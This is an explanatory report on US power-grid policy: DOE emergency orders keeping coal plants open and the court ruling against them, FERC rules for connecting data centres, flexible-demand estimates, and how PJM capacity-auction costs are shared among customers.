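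The Department of Energy's *Order Addressing Arguments Raised on Rehearing* (2026) cites NERC's 2025 summer assessment in defense of the second Campbell order. NERC had put MISO at "elevated" risk that summer, meaning supplies should be adequate in normal conditions but could fall short in extreme ones. That rating is a reason to plan carefully, but it is weak evidence of an emergency lasting 90 days, let alone 630.

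In a joint brief with a Washington think tank, the economists Paul Joskow and Richard Schmalensee told the appeals court that existing planning and markets could deal with the problem (Joskow and Schmalensee (2025), in *Brief of the Niskanen Center*). If a grid operator needs a plant that is due to close, it can already pay the plant to keep running until a replacement is ready. Flexible customers could help too. Researchers at Duke University estimated in February 2025 that the existing grid could serve about 76 gigawatts of new demand if the new customers cut their yearly consumption by 0.25 per cent at the right times. That is more than the data-centre growth DOE assumed, although it is a national total and some regions have much less room.

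### The ruling against the first Campbell order

Michigan, Illinois, Minnesota and a group of environmental organisations challenged the first order in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The administration argued that the law lets DOE act before blackouts begin and pointed to rising demand from data centres and factories, according to Particle.news' *D.C. Circuit Weighs Challenge to DOE Orders Keeping Michigan Coal Plant Running*. A practical argument for DOE's position is that a closed plant loses its workers, permits and fuel contracts, so nobody can reopen it when a cold spell arrives.

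The challengers replied that DOE's reading had no clear limit. At the May 2026 hearing, the discussion turned to whether a president could use the same power against climate change, which also calls for action before the worst damage occurs. Michigan's lawyer, Lucas Wollenzien, said that section 202(c) was only for cases with no alternative and regulators had other powers for long-term problems.

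On 11 September the three judges ruled unanimously against DOE. Gearino, Gopal and Lavelle (2026), in *Court Rules Against Trump Order to Keep Costly Michigan Coal Plant Running*, called it the first defeat for this series of orders. The court gave three main reasons:

- **Wording:** The listed grounds describe a substantial shortage that calls for immediate action.
- **Structure:** Sections 202(a) and (b), which come first, rely on voluntary planning and on requests from states or utilities. Section 202(c) is therefore a last resort.
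- **Division of powers:** States have decided which power plants to build and close for almost a century.

The judges concluded that DOE can step in only when a risk of substantial harm requires immediate action by DOE itself and not by the states. They found that a plant closure Michigan had reviewed and approved did not qualify. They wrote that DOE's reading of the law "invites frequent federal interventions that are unsupported by the statute" (Howland, 2026, *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*).

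West Virginia and other states asked the full court to reconsider, arguing that the judges had limited DOE's powers "at a hard moment for the grid" (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling*). The court has since rejected DOE's bid to overturn the ruling (Howland, *DC Circuit rejects DOE bid to overturn Campbell coal plant decision*, 8 December 2026). DOE can still ask the Supreme Court to review the ruling.

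### Why the orders continue

The court struck down only the first order, which had expired more than a year earlier. Before suing over a later one, challengers must ask DOE to reconsider it and give DOE 30 days to respond. Earthjustice's *Appellate Brief on DOE's Unlawful Orders* (2025) dates DOE's first refusal to reconsider to 28 July 2025, more than two months into a 90-day order. DOE can therefore replace each order before a court is likely to rule on it, though judges could agree to suspend the order in the meantime.

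The ruling should still make later orders easier to defeat, because challengers can bring these cases in the D.C. Circuit wherever the plant is, and that court's panels have to follow its precedent. Challengers have also contested the Indiana, Pennsylvania and Florida orders, and Jones Day's *DOE Orders on Availability of Coal-Fired Power Plants Challenged in Court* (2026) notes that other petitions were on hold until the judges decided the Michigan case.

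DOE seems to have adjusted its orders in response to the ruling. In its earlier summaries of the Campbell and Eddystone orders, it told grid operators to run the plants as cheaply as possible. In the November summaries, it added that they should do so "only during the hours necessary to meet the emergency". It also based the seventh Campbell order on the coming winter and on a federal review of Winter Storm Fern. A severe storm might meet the court's test for a few days, but DOE would find it harder to show that an entire winter does.

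Congress could settle the question. One Senate bill would let DOE delay a closure only if the grid operator asked and nothing else would meet the emergency. A House bill would limit section 202(c) to emergencies that exist now or will occur within six months.

### Whether the plants ran when the grid was short

Energy Secretary Chris Wright says that keeping plants like Campbell available "has prevented blackouts and likely saved lives". DOE said Campbell produced more than 650 megawatts, a little under half its capacity, every day before and during Winter Storm Fern. Other plants were less useful. Craig's unit had a broken valve when DOE ordered it to stay available in December 2025, and one of the two Schahfer units had been out of service since July with a damaged turbine.

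A plant that runs throughout a storm may not have prevented a blackout. Campbell may only have replaced a more expensive plant that would otherwise have run. To support Wright's claim, DOE would have to show that MISO's spare capacity at some hour was smaller than Campbell's output. DOE's published evidence on Campbell does not show this.

MISO values electricity that customers lose in a shortage at $10,000 per megawatt-hour. At that value, Campbell would have to prevent about 20,000 megawatt-hours of outages a year to justify its $200 million annual cost. That equals 14 hours at full output, nearly six times the 2.4 hours of shortage that planners normally accept. If outages cost customers three times as much as MISO assumes, about five hours would be enough. The orders would then make sense in a region with a serious shortage, but not in one that meets the normal standard.

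### How far AI demand explains the orders

Officials have justified the policy by citing growing demand, and the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration leans on coal power plants to address rising energy demand* (2026) presented the Campbell orders that way. Data centres reduce the grid's spare capacity, which makes any closure riskier. The link to data centres is most plausible for Eddystone, because PJM serves the largest cluster of them in the country.

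The link to data centres is weaker elsewhere. The seven plants are spread across the country, and their common feature is an approaching closure date. DOE's announcement of the seventh Campbell order mentions winter storms and the dependence of wind and solar power on the weather, but not data centres. The administration also wants to preserve coal plants for their own sake. Data centre growth can be foreseen years in advance, so it is a poor basis for using an emergency authority that the court limits to immediate risks.

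The plants could supply little of the AI industry's demand. Even if every unit worked, their combined 4.8 gigawatts would be less than a tenth of the data-centre growth that DOE assumed by 2030. The plants are also old, and their owners have little reason to pay for major repairs when each order lasts only 90 days.

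## Federal rules for connecting data centres to the grid

Keeping old power plants open does not help a developer whose site has no grid connection. In October 2025 the Department of Energy (DOE) asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to write national rules for connecting large customers, a job that utilities and states had always handled. In June 2026 FERC instead told six grid operators to justify or change their own rules. In October it rejected most of a plan from PJM, the largest operator, and in November the operators filed new proposals.

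### How a data centre gets a connection

Procedures differ between utilities, but a large connection usually takes six steps:

1. The developer picks a site and asks the local utility for a certain number of megawatts by a certain date.
2. Engineers simulate the grid with the new demand added. They look for lines and transformers that would overload, especially if another line failed.
3. The utility and the grid operator list the upgrades the grid needs and estimate their cost.
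4. The developer signs contracts for the connection and the electricity, and posts a deposit or other security.
5. The utility obtains permits, orders equipment and builds.
6. The data centre starts drawing power in stages as its buildings open.

In PJM, the utility usually deals with the grid operator on the data centre's behalf. The utility can add a large customer by notifying PJM and amending its existing service agreement, according to FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026). A company that needs new transmission service has to apply, and PJM studies the application in the same queue as new power plants.

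Construction usually takes longer than the studies. A site beside a substation with spare capacity may have power within a year or two, but a new high-voltage line can take five to ten years. Large transformers often take more than two years to arrive. Some upgrades are needed far from the data centre, because new demand changes the flow of power over a wide area. Buckeye, an Ohio electricity cooperative, told FERC that about ten gigawatts of growth in Dominion's part of PJM, mostly from data centres, had led to roughly $12 billion of transmission investment across the region, or about $1.2 million per megawatt.

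### Why the queue is longer than the list of real projects

If a developer wants 300 megawatts and applies in five places to see which utility can serve it first, the utilities together record 1,500 megawatts of demand. Engineers study later requests assuming that the earlier projects will go ahead. When an earlier project withdraws, the engineers may have to repeat the work, because the next project may need different upgrades.

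This makes forecasts hard to trust. PJM expected its peak demand to grow by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, with data centres accounting for 30 of them. It later lowered its forecast for 2030 by less than one gigawatt. Commonwealth Edison, the utility that serves Chicago, told PJM to expect 11 gigawatts of additional demand by 2040, six more than it had reported a year earlier.

Application fees discourage only the least serious developers. The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid in much of the Great Plains, charges a $10,000 fee and takes a deposit of up to $300,000 for its main study of a large customer. At those rates, a company planning a $30 billion campus could apply in a dozen places for less than $4 million.

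Commitments that grow with the size of the request work better. In 2025 AEP Ohio began to require new data centres to pay for at least 85 per cent of the power they had asked for, even if they used less. Its queue shrank from about 30 gigawatts to 13. Some of the projects that left the queue may have moved to other states, but many were probably never firm plans.

### What DOE asked FERC to do

Energy Secretary Chris Wright sent FERC his proposal on 23 October 2025 under section 403 of the 1977 law that created DOE. That section lets the Secretary propose rules on matters within FERC's authority and set a reasonable deadline for final action. FERC must take final action but can reject the proposal. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Administration Tees up Major Expansion of FERC Jurisdiction Over Large-Load Interconnections* (2025) calls the power "seldom-used". Rick Perry, Energy Secretary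 in Trump's first term, used it in 2017 to seek extra payments for coal and nuclear plants, and FERC unanimously rejected his proposal.

Wright gave FERC until 30 April 2026. His proposal, published as the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy's Direction that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission Initiate Rulemaking* (2025), sets out 14 principles. These would change the most for data centres:

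- **Size:** The rules would cover new customers above 20 megawatts that connect directly to transmission lines. FERC has used the same threshold for large power plants since 2003.
- **Commitment:** Customers would pay standard study deposits, prove that their projects were ready and face penalties for withdrawing.
- **Speed:** Customers that let the grid operator curtail them, meaning temporarily cut their power, would get a faster study. DOE asked whether 60 days would be enough.
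- **Cost:** Customers would pay for all the grid upgrades that the studies assigned to them.

DOE also wanted engineers to study customers and power plants together, and to judge a combined site by how much power it would exchange with the grid. In DOE's example, a 500-megawatt customer shares a site with a 600-megawatt power plant. The owner could ask for the right to send out 100 megawatts and draw none, so the grid would need to handle only that amount. The site would need equipment that physically prevented it from exceeding those limits. If the plant broke down, the customer would have to shut down or use its own backup supply.

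Large developers could afford the full cost of upgrades. At the $1.2 million per megawatt implied by Buckeye's figures, a one-gigawatt site would owe $1.2 billion, or 4 per cent of a $30 billion investment. Deciding which upgrades a customer caused is harder, since a new line may also replace old equipment or serve other users. DOE left open whether customers should get the money back through credits over several years. If they did, other grid users would eventually bear much of the cost.

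### Who has authority over the connection

The dispute arises when retail customers connect directly to interstate transmission lines, because states regulate retail service and FERC regulates the lines. Wright acknowledged that FERC had not historically exercised authority over these connections.

DOE argued that connecting a customer is like connecting a power plant, which FERC already regulates as part of access to transmission. It also argued that customer connections directly affect wholesale prices. States would still control retail sales and decide where companies could build power plants.

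Supreme Court precedent gives DOE some support. In *New York v. FERC* (2002), the court said that FERC's authority over interstate transmission applies whether the electricity goes to a reseller or directly to a consumer. But it allowed FERC to leave the states in charge of transmission that utilities sell as part of ordinary retail service, and it did not rule on who regulates a customer's physical connection.

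State regulators replied that connecting a customer is part of retail service. States decide which utility serves an area, what it must provide and how it recovers the cost. If FERC could order a connection, a utility might have to serve a data centre before its state had approved the plants to supply it. The states can also cite *FERC v. Electric Power Supply Association* (2016), which DOE cites to support its own position. In that case the Supreme Court let FERC regulate practices that directly affect wholesale prices, but said it could not regulate retail sales, however much they affected those prices.

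Companies' positions matched their business interests. Microsoft and the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, asked for clear and consistent rules, which would make it easier to compare sites in different states. Constellation, which owns nuclear plants and wants to sell their output to data centres, complained of long delays. Utilities that own plants and lines under state regulation had more to lose from a federal procedure, because they negotiate directly with new customers and plan their systems with state approval. Associations of municipal utilities and cooperatives worried that their members would pay for lines built for data centres that never opened.

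FERC has a stronger case when it regulates how a grid operator studies and provides transmission, which is plainly a transmission service, than when it tries to make a utility accept a retail customer. In its decisions since then, FERC has mostly kept to regulating transmission.

### Data centres beside power plants

A developer can try to avoid the wait by connecting its data centre to a power plant's own equipment, an arrangement called co-location. The data centre then draws little from the wider grid while the plant is running, but may still need the grid when the plant stops. If the plant already exists, the power it sends to the data centre is no longer available to other customers. In November 2024 FERC rejected an agreement that would have let an Amazon data centre take more power directly from the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania.

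On 18 December 2025 FERC found that PJM's rules on co-location were too unclear to be lawful. It told PJM to offer these services:

| Service | What the data centre can draw from the grid |
|---|---|
| Full network service | Its whole demand. Until the upgrades are finished, PJM can interrupt the supply. |
| Firm contract demand | A fixed maximum, which PJM plans to provide at all times |
| Non-firm contract demand | A fixed maximum, but only when the grid has room |

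For example, an 800-megawatt data centre beside a 700-megawatt plant could reserve 100 megawatts of firm service, and PJM would have to plan for only those 100. If the plant failed, the data centre would have to cut its demand by seven-eighths almost at once, or start its backup generators.

Under the interim version of full service, a data centre can open years before the last upgrade is complete. It pays the normal transmission rate but no charge for generation capacity, according to *FERC Directs Co-Location Reforms in PJM* (2025) by the law firm Morgan Lewis. This exemption is fair if PJM does cut off the data centre's power in a shortage, because nobody then has to keep a power plant in reserve for it.

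Sidley's *FERC Charts a New Path for Large Load Co-Location in PJM* (2026) notes that FERC claimed authority over the power plant's connection and the transmission service, but declined to decide who regulates the data centre's connection. In June 2026, FERC set some of the terms for the new transmission services and told PJM to revise others. Even a data centre that plans to draw no power from the grid must have a transmission service, for zero megawatts.

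### The June 2026 orders

FERC missed Wright's deadline. In April it promised to act by June, and on 18 June its five commissioners voted unanimously to issue a set of orders to the six grid operators they regulate. About 200 million people live in the operators' regions, according to *US energy regulator moves to speed up data center projects* (Deutscher, 2026).

The orders rely on section 206 of the Federal Power Act, which lets FERC replace a grid operator's rules if it finds them unjust or unreasonable. FERC made only a preliminary finding. It gave the operators 60 days to defend their rules or say how they would fix them, and 30 days to report how they would secure enough generation for large customers. FERC said the regions differed too much for a single set of rules to be efficient.

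The PJM order shows how far FERC departed from DOE's proposal. The law firm Akin Gump's *FERC Directs PJM Interconnection to Revise Tariff to Expedite Data Center Development* (2026) describes the order's terms in detail.

| | DOE's proposal | FERC's order to PJM |
|---|---|---|
| Form | One national rule | Separate orders to six grid operators |
| Customers covered | Above 20 megawatts | 50 megawatts or more, as a suggested definition |
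| What FERC would regulate | The customer's connection to transmission lines | How PJM studies and provides transmission for the customer |
| Length of study | Perhaps 60 days for customers that accept curtailment | No more than 60 to 90 days for any large customer |
| Cost of upgrades | The customer pays in full | A contract makes the customer bear the costs and the risk |

Fifty megawatts is enough to power about 36,000 H100s at 1.4 kilowatts per chip. A smaller data centre would fall outside FERC's definition, so the new procedure would not apply to it, although several such data centres together could strain the same part of the grid.

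The contract deals with projects that use less power than they requested. If PJM built lines for 500 megawatts and the data centre used only 200, the customer would still have to pay for the full 500. FERC also suggested financial commitments that rise during the study, and wanted customers to disclose similar requests elsewhere in the region. PJM would publish the cost of upgrades for large customers in a searchable form, so that state regulators could see which customers were causing which costs.

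FERC was also concerned about reliability. In July 2024 a fault on a line in northern Virginia caused data centres drawing about 1,500 megawatts to switch to backup power together. The sudden drop in demand pushed up the voltage, and operators had to act quickly to lower it. FERC therefore asked PJM to consider rules on how data centres behave during a fault and how fast they change their demand. SPP already limits changes to 20 megawatts a minute, so a 500-megawatt site there needs 25 minutes to go from zero to full power. In October the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) asked FERC to let it register the owners and operators of large computing sites, a step towards making them follow its reliability standards.

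The orders did not immediately change any connection rules, and they exclude Texas's main grid and regions without a grid operator. Chairman Laura Swett wrote that FERC could still adopt a general rule later, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Accelerating Grid Access for Large Loads*. Howland (2026) reports in *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision* that Commissioner David LaCerte warned the operators that FERC would write the solutions itself if they failed to, and called this "a statement of duty".

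FERC's cautious orders protect it for now from lawsuits over its authority, according to analysts quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Energy Regulator Staves Off Critique in New Data Center Orders* (2026). But that protection may not last once FERC imposes new terms. White & Case question whether FERC has enough evidence about each operator, because it relied mainly on comments about DOE's national proposal.

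Wright and his deputy welcomed the orders, even though FERC had given them less than they asked for. Consumer advocates from five states were less satisfied, saying FERC had failed to settle how PJM divides the cost of upgrades among its customers (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*). A contract with one data centre does not help other customers if PJM classes a new line as a general improvement and charges everyone for it. DOE addressed customer costs again in a separate filing in October.

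### Why FERC rejected PJM's plan

PJM had already been working on a different problem, which is that the region may not have enough power plants to supply a new data centre even where its lines have room for one. The independent monitor of PJM's market wanted large customers to wait in a queue until there was enough generation and transmission for them. PJM's board preferred to let them connect but require them to either bring their own new capacity or accept curtailment, according to RTO Insider's *FERC Denies IMM Complaint to Establish PJM Authority to Reject Large Loads*. FERC denied the monitor's complaint.

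Both approaches protected existing customers. The monitor's queue would have kept data centres waiting for power plants that might take years to build. Under PJM's plan, data centres could have opened sooner, but they would have been the first to lose power in a shortage.

In June 2026 FERC approved one part of the board's programme, a fast track for up to ten large power plant projects a year. On 9 October it rejected most of the rest. It accepted PJM's definition of a large customer and a register of such customers, but turned down the interim service and the rules for bringing new capacity. According to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Practice*, FERC rejected these proposals because parts of the plan appeared to fall outside its jurisdiction and PJM had not shown that other parts were reasonable and free of undue discrimination.

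The first objection concerns the division of powers between federal and state regulators. PJM provides transmission to utilities and can tell a utility to reduce demand in an emergency. But if PJM decides which of the utility's retail customers must lose power, it starts to control retail service, which states regulate. Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*, reports that FERC thought the plan intruded on state authority.

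It is harder to decide whether PJM's plan was discriminatory. Two identical data centres put the same strain on the grid during a heatwave, even if one connected in 2025 and the other in 2027, but the plan would have put the whole burden on the newer one. PJM can argue that the region had enough power before the newer centre connected, but that argument also applies to every other customer whose demand has grown since.

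The rejection can be reconciled with the June orders, in which FERC pressed operators to offer services for flexible customers, because those services are voluntary and mainly deal with a shortage of transmission. PJM wanted to make curtailment a condition for customers that did not bring new generation, and states have much more authority over whether there is enough generation.

States can still approve retail contracts that let a utility cut off a data centre before other customers. This will be difficult in PJM because its grid crosses many state borders. If Virginia required its data centres to accept curtailment, customers in Ohio would share the benefit, but Virginia might lose investment to Ohio. Texas has an easier task because it alone regulates nearly all of its main grid. A 2025 Texas law requires new customers of 75 megawatts or more to have equipment that lets the utility cut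 them off in an emergency.

### What the grid operators proposed in November

FERC had allowed grid operators to seek up to 90 extra days, and the major operators filed their proposals on 16 November. PJM wants to study large customers and power plants together in a one-year review. Other operators focused on flexible demand, rules for customers that bring their own capacity, and clearer information about costs (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

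PJM's review would take at least four times as long as the 60 to 90 days FERC suggested in June. A joint study could still save time overall. If a new power plant and a new data centre are close together, the plant's output may never reach the lines that would otherwise have overloaded, so neither project would have to wait for an upgrade. An annual review also requires fewer repeat studies than handling requests one at a time. But a developer with a simple site that needs no upgrades would have to wait for everyone else's results.

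SPP has a faster process for some projects. In January 2026 FERC approved SPP's separate procedure for power plants that serve a particular large customer and are no more than two substations away from it. In June FERC approved an interruptible service that lets such customers take power for up to seven years while they arrange firm supplies. The seven-year limit gives them a reason to finish those arrangements, but SPP may face a hard decision in 2033 if a large employer still lacks enough firm power.

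### How much demand a flexible grid could take

Duke University researchers estimate that the existing grid has room for 76 gigawatts of flexible new demand, assuming the new customers make only very small cuts in their electricity use. They also calculated how much more demand the grid could serve if those customers cut back further. They used nine years of hourly data from 22 regions that together account for about 95 per cent of US peak demand.

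| Share of yearly consumption cut | New demand the grid could serve | Hours a year with some cut | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 per cent | 76 gigawatts | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5 per cent | 98 gigawatts | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1 per cent | 126 gigawatts | 366 | 2.5 hours |

A 100-megawatt data centre that cut its annual consumption by 0.25 per cent would save 2,190 megawatt-hours. It could do this by shutting down completely for 22 hours, or by reducing its demand by about a quarter for 85 hours. In nearly 90 per cent of the hours when cuts were needed, the new customers could keep at least half their demand.

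The researchers assumed that each region could safely serve new demand up to its highest past peak. They did not model limits on transmission lines inside a region, and they assumed that the power plants that met those peaks would still be available. A data centre at the end of a congested line might therefore need a grid upgrade no matter how flexible it was. With cuts of 0.5 per cent, the estimate for PJM is 18 gigawatts, well below the data-centre growth PJM expected by 2030.

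The cost of the cuts looks small beside the cost of waiting. If a one-gigawatt site has to earn $3 billion a year, losing 0.25 per cent of its output costs about $7.5 million, slightly less than opening one day late. An owner should gladly accept that loss to connect a year sooner. Many are still reluctant, because they have promised their own customers uninterrupted service and cannot know how often the grid operator will ask them to cut their power use. These requests would also tend to come on the same hot afternoons or cold mornings, when other data centres in the region have no spare capacity to take over their work.

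### What data centres have shown they can do

A data centre can cut its use of grid power without stopping its chips if it has batteries or generators. Diesel generators are common, but their air permits usually limit how long they can run outside an emergency. When backup power isn't available, the operator has to slow the chips, postpone work or move it elsewhere. It is easier to delay training runs and large batches of data processing for a few hours than to delay answers to customers' questions.

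In a 2025 trial in Phoenix with Nvidia, Oracle and local utilities, the start-up Emerald AI cut the power use of a 256-chip cluster by 25 per cent for three hours when electricity demand was high. Its software slowed or paused flexible jobs and protected urgent ones. The cut was about as deep as the Duke researchers' average for the 0.25 per cent case, and it lasted longer.

But at 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the cluster would have used only about 0.36 megawatts, and a 50-megawatt site is 140 times as large. The trial did not test the rarer hours when a data centre might have to cut its demand by more than half. It also used a mix of jobs chosen for the experiment, and a site that runs one large training job or serves users around the clock may have less work it can postpone.

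Google reduced the power that its machine-learning work drew during three grid events in Omaha in 2024, and in August 2025 it signed agreements with Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority to do the same when the utilities need it. A utility can build fewer lines or plants because of such an agreement only if it is sure that the cut will happen on the day when the grid is most strained. SPP requires equipment that can disconnect a large customer remotely, so that it does not have to rely on the customer's software.

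## Who pays for the new power supply in the PJM region

A data centre with a grid connection still needs power plants to supply it. In the PJM region, home to 67 million people, all customers share the cost of keeping enough plants available. PJM buys that availability in capacity auctions, whose total cost rose from $2.2 billion for 2024/25 to $16.4 billion for 2028/29. The White House and the region's governors want data centres to pay for the extra plants they need, but PJM has had to postpone the special auction for those plants until March 2027.

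### How the capacity auction sets a price

PJM forecasts peak demand for a future year running from June to May. It adds a reserve of about 20 per cent to meet planners' usual standard, which allows for a supply shortfall on one day in ten years. Power plant owners then offer their capacity at a price. PJM counts only the output it expects from a plant when the grid is under most strain, so a solar farm counts for much less than its maximum output. PJM accepts the cheapest offers first and pays every successful bidder the same price, in dollars per megawatt per day. Plants earn separate income from the electricity they generate.

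The capacity price falls as supply rises relative to PJM's requirement. PJM pays the maximum price if supply is 99 per cent of the requirement, half the maximum at 101.5 per cent and nothing at 106 per cent, according to *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report for New Jersey's utility regulator.

Small increases in demand can therefore be expensive. The latest requirement was about 156,000 megawatts, and the maximum price would have been about $555 without a separate cap. On the steep part of the curve, another 1,000 megawatts of demand would raise the price by about $71 if no more plants entered the auction. Customers would pay that increase on all 138,000 megawatts in the auction, or an extra $3.6 billion a year.

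PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) gives these results:

| Delivery year | Price per megawatt-day | Simulated price without the cap | Megawatts bought | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | no cap applied | 147,479 | $2.2 billion |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | no cap applied | 135,684 | $14.7 billion |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $388.57 | 134,205 | $16.1 billion |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $529.80 | 134,478 | $16.4 billion |
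| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $554.72 | 138,318 | $16.4 billion |

In the first two years some areas paid higher local prices, which the totals include.

The cap came from an agreement between PJM and Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro. The agreement limits the price to about $325 and sets a floor of about $175 to reassure investors. In February 2026, PJM's board decided to extend both limits to the 2028/29 and 2029/30 auctions, according to S&P Global (2026). The price has reached the cap in every auction since the agreement.

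PJM's simulation showed that without the price cap, the 2028/29 auction would have cost $13.3 billion more and bought only 77 more megawatts. But PJM based the simulation on offers that plant owners made with the cap in place. Several years of higher prices might have persuaded them to build more plants or keep old ones open.

Even at the capped price, PJM bought 6,831 megawatts less than it needed to meet its reliability standard. It had also fallen short in the previous auction, for the first time in its history. PJM (2026) says it can still operate the grid with the smaller reserve, but at greater risk.

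### From the auction to a household bill

The 2028/29 price can be converted into a rough household cost in three steps:

1. $325 × 138,318 megawatts × 365 days = $16.4 billion.
2. Customers covered by the auction use roughly 760 million megawatt-hours a year, so the average cost is about $21.60 per megawatt-hour.
3. A household that uses 10 megawatt-hours a year would pay about $216, or $18 a month.

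At the 2024/25 price, the same capacity would cost the household about $19 a year.

Actual bills will differ. Households use more electricity at peak times than factories do, so their share may be larger. Some utilities own power plants and can use the auction income to reduce their customers' bills. Others have bought capacity at a fixed price under private contracts. PJM therefore warns that $16.4 billion is not the full amount customers will pay as a result of the auction.

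Wholesale costs have already risen sharply. The company that monitors PJM's market, Monitoring Analytics, compared the first half of 2026 with the same months of 2025:

| Cost per megawatt-hour | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity itself | $49.21 | $72.68 |
| Capacity | $6.39 | $19.61 |
| Transmission | $18.82 | $19.88 |
| Total, including smaller items | $76.16 | $114.50 |

Capacity accounted for about a third of the increase, according to the figures in Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026). Most of the rest came from the price of electricity itself, which was exceptionally high in January during Winter Storm Fern.

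Retail bills rise by a smaller percentage because they also cover local power lines and other costs. PJM estimated that the 2026/27 auction would add 1.5 to 5 per cent to some customers' bills, according to Energy Central. The previous auction had a larger effect. Lahvis and colleagues report that average bills in New Jersey rose by roughly 17 to 20 per cent in 2025, partly because of capacity prices. New Jersey is especially exposed because its utilities buy nearly all their capacity through the auction.

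### How much the data centres add

Monitoring Analytics attributes $6.3 billion of the latest auction's cost, or 38 per cent, to data centres. Over the last four auctions, it attributes $29.4 billion to them, or 46 per cent of the total. It estimates these amounts by calculating what each auction would have cost with data centres removed from the demand forecast, then comparing the result with the actual cost.

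Forecast data-centre demand rose from 7,927 megawatts for 2025/26 to 21,470 for 2028/29. Data centres' estimated share of the cost still fell, partly because the price is capped. Once the price reaches the $325 cap, another data centre makes the shortage worse without raising the price.

Other customers would pay $4.2 billion of the $6.3 billion that data centres add to the total, or roughly $60 a year for the household in the example. Data centres account for about 13 per cent of PJM's requirement, so they would pay about $2.1 billion of the $16.4 billion total. Everyone else would pay $14.3 billion, compared with $10.1 billion if there were no data centres.

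Another weakness of the method is that it holds the supply of power plants constant. If demand had been lower for several years, owners might have closed more plants and the price might have risen anyway. The monitor accepts part of this objection, and RTO Insider quotes it as saying that supply and demand might eventually have become tight without data centres, but slowly enough for companies to respond.

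Removing 21,470 megawatts of household or factory demand from the forecast would also lower the price. The monitor blames data centres because they are the customers whose demand is growing quickly. This reasonably explains the recent price rise, but it does not prove that it is fair to charge an old data centre more than a factory that uses the same amount of power.

Much of the demand from data centres is still only a forecast. If a data centre never opens, customers will have paid a higher price to reserve power for it.

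### Whether data centres can lower bills

A new customer can reduce other customers' bills by sharing the fixed costs of the grid. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion a year on its wires and sells 10 million megawatt-hours, an average of $100 each. A data centre then buys another 2 million megawatt-hours. If serving it adds $100 million a year to the utility's costs, the average falls to about $92. If it adds $300 million, the average rises to about $108.

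Research from outside PJM supports the optimistic case, but it is a poor guide to a region that is short of power plants. In 2025, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found that US states where electricity use grew faster between 2019 and 2024 generally had smaller increases in real electricity prices. But many utilities had spare capacity in those years, and companies may have chosen states where electricity was already cheap.

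A 2025 study that Amazon commissioned from the consultancy E3 estimated that a typical 100-megawatt Amazon data centre would pay its utility $3.4 million more that year than it cost to serve. Amazon has an interest in this result, but a surplus is plausible where a utility charges a large customer for everything built to serve it.

Virginia's legislative audit commission found in December 2024 that data centres were paying their share of costs under existing rates, but that their rapid growth could add $14 to $37 a month, before inflation, to a typical Dominion household's bill by 2040. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and North Carolina State universities estimated in 2025 that data centres and cryptocurrency mining could raise average US generation costs by 8 per cent by 2030, and by more than 25 per cent in parts of Virginia.

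There is little sign so far that data centres in PJM are lowering other customers' costs by sharing them. From the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, electricity use grew by 2.5 per cent, but the transmission cost per megawatt-hour rose by 5.6 per cent. A data centre can also raise the price everyone pays for capacity in PJM's auction, even if it pays for all the power lines it needs.

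### Slow construction and the design of the auction

The auctions have attracted less new capacity each time, even though high prices should encourage companies to build. New plants and upgrades provided about 2,700 megawatts in the 2026/27 auction, 774 in the next and 525 in the latest, according to Power Magazine. The 525 megawatts were less than half a per cent of what PJM bought, so nearly all the money will go to existing plants. A plant with 1,000 megawatts of accredited capacity will receive about $119 million for 2028/29, compared with less than $11 million at the 2024/25 price.

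These payments may keep some old plants open, but they do little to speed up construction. PJM held the latest auction about 23 months before the delivery year, while a developer may wait four years for a gas turbine. PJM (2025) said in July that more than 46,000 megawatts of projects it had already approved were still unbuilt, and cited permits, supply chains and changing costs as reasons.

The auction also guarantees a price for only one year, while the owner of a new plant has to repay loans over decades. Lahvis and colleagues conclude that a one-year guarantee is not enough to attract the investment the region needs, and PJM reached a similar conclusion in May 2026. Developers also do not know how many data centres will open or what the auction rules will be in a few years.

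New Jersey raised this objection two decades ago, when PJM designed the auction. In 2011 the state tried to buy 2,000 megawatts of new capacity under 15-year contracts. Federal courts struck the programme down because it interfered with wholesale prices, which only FERC may regulate. The Supreme Court rejected a similar Maryland programme in *Hughes v. Talen Energy Marketing* (2016).

*Full of Cold Air* (Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), an analysis for SemiAnalysis, reconstructs the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity it needs and estimates that errors in the model cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. SemiAnalysis sells access to its own version of the model, so it benefits from attention to the errors.

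The $12 billion cannot simply be subtracted from the monitor's estimate for data centres. A model that overstates the capacity needed and a surge in demand both push the price up the same steep curve, and each raises the price more when the other is present. If PJM corrected its model, data centres would also cost other customers less.

### The January call and the companies' pledge

In January 2026 the White House and the governors of all 13 PJM states called on PJM to hold an emergency auction for new power plants. They wanted it to offer 15-year contracts and to charge data centres that had not arranged their own supply, even if they later used less power than planned. They also asked PJM to extend the price cap. The statement did not bind PJM, which needs FERC's approval to change its auction rules, but PJM's board announced a similar plan that month.

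On 4 March, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies promised at the White House to protect consumers from price rises caused by their data centres. Under this Ratepayer Protection Pledge, large users are to pay for the power plants and grid equipment needed to serve them. The pledge is voluntary, so a household cannot use it to claim a refund, and it does not cover developers that have not signed it. Its terms become enforceable only where regulators or utilities write them into rates or contracts.

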